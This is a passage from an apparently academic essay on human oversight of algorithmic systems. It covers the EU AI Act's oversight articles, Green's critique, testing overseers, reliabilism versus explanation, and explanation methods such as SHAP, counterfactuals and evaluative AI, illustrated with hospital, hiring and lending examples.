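The EDPS describes a case in which these conditions were not met. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some managers also discouraged or forbade overrides. So the advisers had little of the knowledge in points (a) and (c), and in some offices they had the power in point (d) only formally.

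The EDPS also recommends regular external audits of both the people and the software. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 percent of cases. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because if the system were right 95 percent of the time, ideal officers would agree with it about that often. An auditor would need to know what the officers did when the system was wrong.

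### Green's objection

All of these rules assume that suitable people with suitable information can do the job. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 such policies. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm by giving a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that a person will check it, and both the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to that person when the check fails.

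Some failures support a broader version of this objection, because they had causes other than a lack of knowledge and better instructions for use would not have helped. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients debt notices when their reported income did not match tax data. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the notices, but management put volume ahead of accuracy and many staff processed them without proper review.

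Green proposes institutional review rather than simply removing the human. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show with empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The EDPS also recommends institutional review before deployment, and says organisations should reject some systems outright instead of relying on a person to contain them.

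Defenders of the AI Act can partly answer this charge by pointing out that the Act does not rely on oversight alone. Oversight under Article 14 is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, which include accuracy and risk management. So a vendor can't lawfully sell bad CT software just because a radiologist will look at the scans. But the more a regulator relies on the overseer to deal with the remaining risks, the more it matters whether she can, and nothing in Articles 13, 14 or 26 expressly requires anyone to test her ability to do so.

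Another reply is that Green writes about government algorithms, many of which predict things the overseer can't observe, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, whereas a radiologist can look at the scan. I think this is right, so the objection is stronger in some jobs than in others. It is strongest where the overseer has no independent way to tell that an output is wrong, because more information about the system's general accuracy won't give her one.

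### Testing real overseers

The natural remedy is to require a test. Before a hospital relied on its radiologists to catch the software's errors, it would show them scans with the software's outputs, some of them wrong, and count how many errors they caught. The test would also need plenty of correct outputs, since otherwise a radiologist could pass by rejecting everything.

Green's demand for empirical evidence is one of several similar proposals. The legal scholar Johann Laux, whose work the EDPS summarises, wants institutions to test their human oversight empirically and publish the results. The EDPS calls for standard metrics of how well overseers detect and correct errors. Airport security offers a working model. Its Threat Image Projection software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether they spotted them.

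A serious objection is that a precise test takes a lot of time. If a radiologist catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for her true detection rate runs from 56 to 94 percent. If she catches 80 of 100, it narrows to about 71 to 87 percent. But if only one output in twenty is wrong, as might be realistic, a test with 100 errors needs 2,000 scans. The hospital could save time by planting errors more densely, but radiologists who keep meeting errors will probably become more suspicious than they are in ordinary work, so the test would overestimate how many errors they usually catch. Pooling results across a department would help, but it would hide who misses the most.

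It is also unclear who should run the test. The vendor can run it before the software goes on sale, but with volunteers rather than the hospital's night shift. The hospital can test its own staff, but it may lack the planted cases and has an interest in a good result. The vendor could sensibly supply the cases and show that oversight can work with its display. The hospital would then check that oversight works with its own staff, and repeat the check after a major change such as a new scanner. Article 14 already allows measures that the provider identifies and the deployer carries out, so a standard could introduce this arrangement without a new law.

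## Must an overseer understand the system, or is evidence of its reliability enough?

Since the AI Act does not require every high-risk system to explain its outputs, a hospital could give its radiologists a well-documented record of the software's accuracy and nothing about how it reaches a result. Some philosophers argue that a radiologist cannot decide responsibly without knowing why the software produced its result in the case in front of her. Others argue that a good enough record can justify her trust, just as doctors can prescribe a drug without knowing how it works.

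### The case for reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, defend the view that an overseer must understand the system. They use the example of Herbert, a manager who makes hiring decisions using a recommendation system. The system is accredited, so Herbert reasonably believes it is fair. It recommends against an applicant called April, and he rejects her. But the recommendation came from a bias against Black women.

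Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but not that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues apply the knowledge condition for moral responsibility and conclude that he is not responsible for the discrimination. Perhaps nobody is, since the developers may have had no way to foresee this output and may even have built the least biased system possible.

An explanation could close this gap. If it cited April's race, Herbert would know that he was about to make a decision based on her race. If it cited her university, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the university is historically Black and check how the system rates similar candidates.

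A second version of the story doesn't depend on bias. Herbert has read the applications and put April in his top three, for good but not conclusive reasons, but the system leaves her out. It may be wrong, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation he can't tell which, and Baum and colleagues conclude that either keeping her or dropping her would be arbitrary. They reject the reply that such disagreements are too rare to matter, because a recommendation that never changes Herbert's mind is pointless.

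Baum and colleagues propose that systems give "reason explanations", which state the considerations that led to the output, how much each one counted and in what way. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system might treat the bribe as cancelling the value of her degree, as evidence against her character, or as both. If Herbert learned only that the system would have recommended her without the bribe, he would not know which of these it had done. Baum and colleagues accept that a neural network may contain nothing so clearly structured, and suggest building a simpler model that behaves like the original on similar applications. In a later talk, *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain an output by the system's own reasons.

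The word "arbitrary" seems too strong, because Herbert might know how often he is right and how often the system is. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that track records can sometimes settle a disagreement, but argue that the two records may be equally good, and that a record may be hard to establish for a task like hiring.

Even when a system's record is clearly better than the overseer's, relying on that record alone can make her own judgment irrelevant. Suppose a radiologist is right on 90 percent of scans and the software on 95 percent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 14 percent of scans. The software will be right and the radiologist wrong on 9.5 percent of all scans (0.95 × 0.10), and the reverse will be true on 4.5 percent (0.05 × 0.90), so the software will be right in about two-thirds of the disagreements. That gives her a reason to side with it, but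 if she has nothing else to go on, she should do so every time, and her own reading will never change the result.

### Opacity and three kinds of transparency

Those who think evidence of reliability is enough usually begin by pointing out how little of a modern system anyone could understand. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if they do not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at the time. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, interpret these elements as the steps that would justify the result. On their reading, a process is opaque to someone who cannot access and check all of the steps.

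Opacity is therefore relative to a person. An engineer who knows a processor's circuits could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but most people could not. A process is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for anyone to know all its relevant steps. A large neural network that reads CT scans would be essentially opaque even to the engineers who built it.

This definition sets a very high bar, since one unknown step is enough to make a process opaque. It doesn't help a hospital decide which gaps matter. For that, the distinction drawn by Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, is more useful. She separates three things a person might know:

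- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Climate models often lack it because programmers have added many local fixes with no theoretical basis.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists found coding errors when they compared two standard software packages that were supposed to compute the same model.
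- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data of a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could discover this by reading the code.

Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others, and that one may be enough for a given purpose. The reporting radiologist mostly needs run transparency, such as whether the software received the whole scan. The senior radiologist needs the same kind of information across thousands of runs, including which scanner produced each image. Structural transparency is mainly useful to the vendor's engineers.

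Functional transparency is the hardest kind to supply. Creel points out that we may know how a neural network learns without knowing the procedure it has learned. A reason explanation would give Herbert a small amount of functional transparency, limited to cases like April's. Baum and colleagues therefore ask for much less than eliminating opacity in Humphreys's sense, and the fact that nobody can check every step of the computation does not refute them.

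### The case for a tested record

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Doctors would have made better decisions by requiring evidence from good trials than by requiring a good explanation of why a treatment should work.

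Durán and Formanek turn this kind of trust into a theory, computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In their version, a person's belief about the result of a computer simulation is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. They name four sources of evidence for reliability, which would look roughly like this for the CT software:

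| Source | In the CT case |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Engineers check that the code computes what it should, and compare its results with confirmed diagnoses |
| Robustness analysis | Researchers check whether differently built models find the same bleeds |
| History of successes and failures | The hospital looks at how this software and its predecessors have performed |
| Expert knowledge | Radiologists judge whether the design and results make medical sense |

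Goldman's theory does not require a person to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that anyone who relies on a method of testing must be able to give reasons for thinking the method reliable, so a radiologist who trusts good software on a hunch does not meet their standard. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to algorithms more generally and calls it "externalist" because the justification does not depend on showing what happens inside the algorithm.

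In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine and also argue against relying on explanations. Suppose one program diagnoses skin cancer and a second produces a heatmap meant to show how the first reached its diagnosis. The second program is opaque too, so a doctor has no more reason to believe the heatmap than the diagnosis.

This argument applies to a doctor who trusts the heatmap without evidence that it is reliable. But researchers can test an explanation program much as they test a diagnostic one, and a reliabilist should accept the results. An explanation may also point to something the doctor can check for herself without having to trust the program that produced it. Durán and Jongsma themselves accept that transparency can add to the evidence for reliability.

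They also do not want doctors to follow reliable software blindly. In one of their examples, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can trust the prediction, but it does not settle whether they should treat the baby at once.

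### Finding the wrong 5 percent

Suppose a hospital uses a tool to mark referral letters as urgent or routine, and a coordinator approves each mark. The tool is right in 95 percent of cases. The coordinator knows only this figure and the mark on each letter.

Each mark is 19 times as likely to be right as wrong, so she has good reason to believe each one. If she approves all of the next 1,000, she will let through about 50 errors. Rejecting 50 at random would not help, since it would remove only two or three errors along with about 47 correct marks.

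She could read the letters herself, but she can't tell from the record which ones to read. She should therefore read them all if an error costs more than 20 times as much as reading a letter, and otherwise read none. Her belief in each mark may be justified by the standards of computational reliabilism, but she lacks epistemic access to the 50 errors she was hired to catch.

A reliabilist can reply that 95 percent is a poor summary of the record. Validation, as Durán and Formanek describe it, includes checking that a model is accurate enough under the conditions in which people will use it. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 letters are handwritten and the tool gets 30 of them wrong, compared with 20 of the 900 typed letters. If the coordinator knows this, she can find 30 of the 50 errors by reading only the handwritten letters, without needing to know why the tool gets more of them wrong.

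This reply answers much of the objection, but the 20 errors among the typed letters remain. The hospital could divide those letters further by clinic, language or length, but each division leaves fewer past cases to learn from. If the tool made no errors on 20 earlier letters of some type, its true error rate on that type could still be as high as 14 percent. Baum and colleagues also warn that a generally reliable system can fail when features combine in an unusual way, and a hospital is least likely to have a record of such cases.

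An explanation can help with a letter unlike any before it. Suppose a typed letter mentions that the patient's father died of a heart attack, and the tool marks it urgent because it wrongly attributes the heart attack to the patient. If the display highlights that phrase, the coordinator can spot the mistake in seconds, without statistics on how the tool handles letters that mention fathers.

The two sides are closer here than they appear. Both the handwriting statistic and the highlighted phrase are useful because they separate marks that are likely to be wrong from marks that are likely to be right. A reliabilist could treat the marks whose stated reasons look bad to the coordinator as one more subgroup, and count how often the tool is wrong on them. If those marks were wrong no more often than the rest, the explanations would not be helping her find errors.

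### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys raises a different problem for reliabilists. One egregious misidentification hardly changes the success rate of a forensic program that almost always identifies the right suspect, but he argues that it can still be serious enough for us to stop regarding the program as reliable.

Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, accepts that this is a serious challenge. He answers that such errors occur when a source of evidence for reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing, and he sets out conditions for suspending or revising the judgment that an algorithm is reliable. One of his examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost about 37 seconds into a flight. Its guidance software reused a module that had worked well on the earlier Ariane 4, but on Ariane 5 the module had to store a velocity value too large for it. Durán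 says that formal verification, a mathematical check of the code, would have detected the problem.

The defence saves the theory, since a good record on Ariane 4 was never good evidence about a rocket that flew differently. It helps an overseer less, because the overseer must realise before the rocket flies that the evidence is inadequate. With the hospital's new scanner, too, someone has to suspect that the change matters.

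### Approving a system and overseeing an output

Much of the remaining dispute comes from confusing the decision to approve a system with the decision to accept one of its outputs. Whoever approves a system decides about many future outputs together, as the senior radiologist does when she keeps the software on. The comparison with drugs suits her decision, because regulators also approve a drug on evidence about many patients. It suits the reporting radiologist less well, because the hospital already considered the software's average performance when it bought it, and the reporting radiologist's job is to catch the cases the software gets wrong.

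The division is not absolute, because some insight into a system can show that its record is misleading. Durán mentions a well-known program that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on snow in the picture. If all the wolves in the test pictures had also stood in snow, the program would have scored very well. Anyone who approved it on that score would have needed an explanation, or a more varied test, to discover the fault.

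Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that reliabilists also make a mistake by assessing the computer alone, because the reliability of a belief depends on both the computer and the person using it. They imagine a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A new user may feel certain that there is a door, while someone who knows the software's limits will be more cautious. This is another reason for a hospital to test its radiologists and the software together. A slightly less accurate program might be the better choice if radiologists interpret its outputs more accurately.

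Schmidt and Blatt add that the reliability we should demand depends on the moral stakes, and that most users will have to depend on certification because they can't assess the evidence. This seems right for approval, but the accreditation of Herbert's system did not help him with April. Schmidt and Blatt themselves doubt that reliability can replace explanation in every sensitive use.

Other recent papers divide the same way. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want experts to certify the performance of AI systems instead of trying to explain opaque ones after the fact. They argue that if such an explanation matched the original model completely, the model would not be opaque, so the explanation must be inaccurate or of unknown accuracy. Certification is a sensible basis for approval, but it doesn't help the coordinator with the next letter. An imperfect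 explanation can still be useful to her. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* likewise argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions.

In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman and a co-author find a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Their position is reasonable if a doctor can check the output some other way, perhaps by reading the scan herself. Similarly, a mathematician can rely on a computer-checked proof without knowing how an AI system found it.

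One part of the argument for reasons still holds. Suppose the hiring system ranked April low because of her race, but three other applicants were in fact better qualified. Her ranking would count as correct in the system's record, and she would still have a complaint. Herbert owes her more than accuracy, so he needs to know what the ranking depended on. He might find out by resubmitting her application with only her race changed. This would be the kind of behavioural test reliabilists favour, and he would learn one of the system's reasons from it.

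## How can an explanation give an overseer the missing knowledge?

Resubmitting April's application with only her race changed would show Herbert whether race affected her ranking, but not how often the system ranks applicants like her incorrectly. Different types of explanation provide different information, and an overseer needs the type relevant to the decision.

Take a bank that uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will default on a loan. The model recommends refusal when the estimate is above 25 percent, and a loan officer can overrule it. One applicant has a low income and a record of missed payments, and the model puts his risk at 40 percent. The officer might see any of these explanations (the figures are invented):

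| Question | Type of explanation | What the officer might see |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs counted? | Feature attribution | Missed payments added 21 points to the estimate and low income added 7 |
| What would have changed the output? | Counterfactual | Without the missed payments, the estimate would have been 10 percent |
| What do similar cases look like? | Examples | Ten past borrowers with similar records, four of whom defaulted |
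| Why this rather than that? | Contrastive | A smaller loan would not do, because the estimate would still be above 25 percent |
| How sure is the system? | Uncertainty | The true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent |
| Where does it tend to fail? | Error patterns | The model overestimates the risk for people who recently moved to the country |

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to the output. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular type. Twenty-four respondents used it, and between them they named 16 different techniques. Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

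*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, a well-known technique based on a result from game theory. SHAP starts from the model's average estimate for all applicants, adds the facts about this applicant one at a time, and records how far each fact moves the average.

Suppose the bank's model uses only two inputs. Its estimate is 40 percent for people with a low income and missed payments, 20 percent for people with missed payments only, 10 percent for people with a low income only, and 5 percent for everyone else. Half of all applicants have a low income, a fifth have missed payments, and the two are unrelated. The average estimate is then 12 percent overall, 16 percent among people with a low income (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10), and 30 percent among people with missed payments (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20).

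| Order | Low income adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first (12 → 16 → 40) | 4 | 24 |
| Missed payments first (12 → 30 → 40) | 10 | 18 |
| Average | 7 | 21 |

The order matters because the two inputs reinforce each other, so SHAP takes the average over both orders. The scores of 7 and 21 add up to 28, the gap between this applicant's estimate and the average. For a model with n inputs, the score of input i is

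φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the average estimate once those inputs are known. The sum runs over every possible S, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. With 20 inputs, each score requires a sum over more than half a million sets, so programs usually approximate it.

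The officer can use the scores to decide where to look first. If she opens the credit file, she may find that the missed payments belong to the applicant's father, who has the same name.

She cannot tell from the scores what would happen if an input changed. A higher income alone would have brought the estimate down to 20 percent, and the model would have recommended the loan. But she might think income made no difference to the decision, because missed payments score three times as much.

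The scores also depend on whom the bank compares the applicant with. If it compared him only with other people who had missed payments, the average would be 30 percent and his missed payments would score zero. Yet his estimate would fall from 40 to 10 percent if he had not missed those payments.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a family of methods that includes SHAP, a positive score does not imply that raising the input would raise the output, and a zero score does not imply that changing the input would have no effect. For reasonably complex models, someone who has only the scores can't in general do better than guess at these effects. This is a worst-case result, and the scores may be reliable for a particular model, but the paper also reports failures on eight standard datasets. It recommends deciding exactly what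 one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly with the relevant input changed.

### Counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a model gave one output because certain inputs had certain values, and would have given another if those inputs had been different and the rest had stayed the same. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. An overseer can get such an explanation by running the model again with different inputs, and nobody needs to understand the model's internal workings.

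One decision often has several counterfactuals. The bank would have lent to our applicant if he had earned more, or if he had not missed payments. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) points out that the best counterfactual for an applicant is the one he could most easily bring about, and that the bank may not know which that is. The paper gives the example of an applicant who could either pay off debt and save more or find a better-paid job.

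The officer uses counterfactuals differently. Hearing that he would have got the loan if he were ten years younger doesn't help an applicant, but the officer would want to know this. A display designed to advise customers could therefore leave out the counterfactuals that matter most for oversight.

A counterfactual also doesn't establish whether the decision was right. It shows that the model would have approved the loan at a higher income, but the officer still has to judge whether income should matter that much. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a counterfactual remains valid as advice to the applicant only if the bank has not changed the model by the time they reapply.

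### Examples, contrasts, uncertainty and known errors

Examples let the officer use her own sense of which similarities matter. If the four borrowers who defaulted were all students and this applicant has a steady job, she may decide that their defaults are weak evidence about him. But a list of similar cases does not show which similarities affected the model's estimate. The list also includes only people the bank lent to, since the bank can't know whether those it refused would have repaid.

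A contrastive explanation is useful when the officer has an alternative in mind, such as a smaller loan. Miller (2023) objects in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that such an explanation supports only the option the system recommends. The officer would learn why the model did not recommend a smaller loan, but would get no reasons in favour of one. She also could not use the explanation to compare a smaller loan with a third option, such as asking for a guarantor.

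The estimate of 40 percent already expresses uncertainty about whether the applicant will repay. A range of 20 to 60 percent shows that the estimate itself is uncertain, perhaps because the training data contained few people like him. Since the cut-off of 25 percent falls inside the range, the officer has a reason to look more closely, but she can't tell from the range where to look. An explanation of the uncertainty could show her. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested such an explanation in a fact-checking tool. It pointed to the passages that agreed or conflicted and described how they affected the system's certainty.

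Descriptions of error patterns apply to many outputs at once. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) mentions experienced photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it often gets snow wrong. Someone who knows that a system rarely raises false alarms can accept its alarms and concentrate on checking the cases it clears. With such a description, the loan officer would know to take care with recent immigrants, but not whether the model was wrong about this applicant. She would also have no warning of a failure nobody had yet noticed.

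### The case for verifiability

Fok and Weld mainly argue that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. They support this by contrasting tasks, one of which is solving a maze. Suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a route from entrance to exit. Without an explanation, a person can either trust the system or solve the maze herself. If the system draws the route, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall.

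Suppose a system predicts that a defendant will reoffend and lists the weights it gave to age and previous convictions. A judge could understand every weight and still be unable to tell whether the prediction is right, because the outcome lies in the future and depends partly on chance and on facts that nobody recorded. If the weights match what she already believes, they may only make her more confident.

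The maze's solution is hard to find but easy to check, and even an inaccurate system can help with problems like this. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI system sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10 percent of the time, while a person, Avery, is right 80 percent of the time. If the explanations let Avery recognise every correct answer, Avery can accept those and classify the rest alone, and will be right 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 percent of the time.

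Whether an overseer can use an explanation to check an answer depends on the task as well as the explanation's format. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source can settle where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review can't settle whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. An explanation can also let an overseer confirm an answer but not refute it. If a route drawn to show that a maze is solvable crosses a wall, that route fails, but the maze may have another.

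In support, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They classify the explanations in five of these as allowing verification, and in all five the person and the AI system together did better than either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw just the system's answers and confidence scores also did better than either alone.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. The tasks also differ in many ways besides verifiability. For example, trivia questions have definite answers, while predictions about crime and income do not, and any kind of help might work better on questions with definite answers.

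### Help without proof

Some explanations help without showing that an answer is right or wrong. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a blemish on the scan outside the lung, the radiologist has less reason to believe the diagnosis, though the patient may still have cancer. Finding that the missed payments were the father's has the same effect. In an experiment in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), a participant decided that a model had overlooked the age of a house and chose a different price.

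Fok and Weld also use the lung example and accept that exposing a blatant flaw can help. They think this is rare, because a system often has a plausible reason for a wrong answer. It can also have a bad reason for a right answer, which a person might then mistakenly reject. Even if she rightly rejects a wrong answer, she has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves her no time.

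But an overseer may want to catch errors rather than save time. Suppose 100 of the model's next 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the officer has time to investigate 100 recommendations properly. If she picks at random, she will find about ten errors. Now suppose the explanations for 40 of the wrong recommendations and 60 of the right ones contain something odd. If she investigates those 100, she will find 40 errors, even though no explanation proved a recommendation right or wrong.

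Fok and Weld could call this partial verification, since they treat verification as a matter of degree. But if any evidence about correctness counts, their thesis becomes almost impossible to refute. It is more informative as the claim that explanations help when they make errors easier to find. By that standard, an explanation succeeds if it lets an overseer find 40 errors with the effort otherwise needed to find ten. Experiments are needed to determine how often real explanations achieve this.

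Their argument concerns the accuracy, speed and cost of decisions, so it does not cover decisions made on unfair grounds. Like Herbert, the officer needs to know whether race influenced the output, even if the output is correct.

A short list of reasons may leave out what the officer needs to know. US law requires lenders to give people they refuse the "principal reasons" for the decision, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) notes that neither the statutes nor the regulation defines the term well. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a US bank's proposal to choose the reasons by their average Shapley contribution, the kind of score calculated above. If a notice had room for four reasons and race had the fifth-largest score, the notice could be accurate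 about all four but would omit race, the reason the officer most needed to see.

### Measuring verifiability

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing*, turn the idea of verifiability into a metric for language models. A rater first judges whether a model's answer is correct without seeing any justification. A rater then judges the answer with the model's justification, meaning the reasoning or explanation that the model shows the user. The metric divides the answers into four groups:

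| | Verdict wrong without the justification | Verdict right without the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer wrong | FP | TN |
| Model's answer right | FN | TP |

For each group, v is the share of answers that raters judge correctly when they see the justification. Balanced verifiability is the plain average:

v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

Giving the four groups equal weight stops a rater from scoring well by simply trusting a model that is usually right. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90 percent of the time. On this metric, she scores 1 in both groups of right answers and 0 in both groups of wrong answers, so her average is 0.5.

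Zhu and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of five sets, two in mathematics and three in factual knowledge, and used three small language models as raters. To check these raters against people, they asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. Agreement was moderate. The students were right 83.6 percent of the time without justifications and 80.9 percent with them, which gives no sign that the justifications helped. Each student judged eight answers with justifications and eight without, so the difference amounts to about four judgments and could easily be chance.

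More accurate models generally had lower scores, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. On one set of academic questions, OLMo2-7B was right 56 percent of the time and DeepSeek-V3 83 percent. After reading a justification, raters still caught 84 percent of the OLMo errors they had caught without one, but only 28 percent of the DeepSeek errors. One exception was Llama4-Maverick, which was right 90 percent of the time on the competition mathematics but had the highest score of the seven models.

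Some of this may be because a strong model's mistakes tend to be on hard questions, where raters would struggle with any justification. The comparison is also uneven, because the model raters could reason briefly before judging an answer without a justification but had to respond immediately when they saw one.

The score can also be high when the justifications did not help. Suppose a rater is right 80 percent of the time with or without them, and her mistakes fall on different answers each time. She will be right on about 80 percent of each group, so v_bal will be 0.8. The metric is better suited to comparing different justifications for the same answers.

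Zhu and colleagues made such comparisons by rewriting justifications and leaving the answers unchanged. Using numbered steps, a more professional style or simpler language had mixed effects, and all three lowered scores on school arithmetic. Adding expressions of doubt where the model was least confident helped little. Two methods worked better. For mathematics, the rewriting model compared the answer with other attempts at the same question and pointed out where they differed, which raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewrite flagged those the checker found false or could not verify, which raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09.

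Both methods added information that the original justification lacked, which fits Fok and Weld's argument. But the second requires the reader to trust another AI system, so some of the checking shifts to that system's output.

An alternative is to show people the evidence itself. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or ask for more research. They could open the two documents the verdict was based on, and they most often named these documents as the most useful information, whether or not the verdict was right. In early trials, the researchers had asked only whether each claim was true and set no time limit. People tended to read the documents and ignore the AI system. When the evidence is that short, a person may not need the system's answer.

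### Evidence for and against

Miller proposes that AI systems give evidence without necessarily giving an answer. He imagines two friends with excellent judgment, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster tells you what to do and then defends that advice, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. Yet most AI tools that provide explanations behave like Bluster, an approach that *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) calls "recommend and defend".

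Miller's alternative is hypothesis-driven support, or "evaluative AI". In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions to three and lets the doctor explore each. If she picks basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool shows that the lesion's colour, scarring and position on the back support it, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. She can then see the evidence for and against melanoma. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for skin cancer images.

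The proposal draws on research into how experts decide. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions formed an early hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that only gives reasons for its own answer does little to help someone test a hypothesis this way.

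Le and colleagues put the proposal into practice with a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a fact x, it is

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Suppose half of borrowers who default had missed earlier payments, compared with a tenth of those who repay. The weight of missed payments in favour of default is log(0.5/0.1), or about 1.6. If a tenth of defaulters and three-tenths of those who repay have held the same job for ten years, a long-held job has a weight of log(0.1/0.3), or about −1.1, so it counts against default. If the two facts are independent within each group, the weights add up to 0.5, slightly in favour of default. An officer who knows that it was the applicant's father who missed the payments can remove the 1.6, and the remaining −1.1 favours repayment.

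In Le and colleagues' main experiment, 302 people judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. Some saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Others saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, but no prediction. When the model was wrong, people who saw its prediction agreed with it on 74 percent of houses, while people who saw only the evidence agreed with it on 53 percent. But the evidence-only group also disagreed with the model more often when it was right, on 24 percent of houses compared with 18 percent. Both groups took about the same time.

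Because the model was wrong about half the houses, the results favour any display that makes people disagree with it. If the same rates held elsewhere and missing an error were as bad as overruling a correct output, showing all the evidence would help only where the model was wrong more than about 24 percent of the time. The true threshold is probably higher, since someone who rejects a wrong price may pick another wrong one. For a loan model that is right 95 percent of the time, the officer would do better with the recommendation unless missing an error were much worse.

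Evidence can also mislead. For one house, the evidence all favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one, and every participant chose medium, but the price was actually high. Withholding the model's recommendation did not protect them, because the evidence came from the same model.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no difference in overall accuracy when 290 people judged whether sets of words contained a given theme. But people who saw AI recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present than people without AI help. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no clear change, and took 49 seconds per puzzle instead of 29. This "hidden bias" is not obviously harmful, because people without help were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and the recommendations reduced that reluctance. Whether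 a bank or hospital should want such a shift depends on which it considers worse, false alarms or missed cases.

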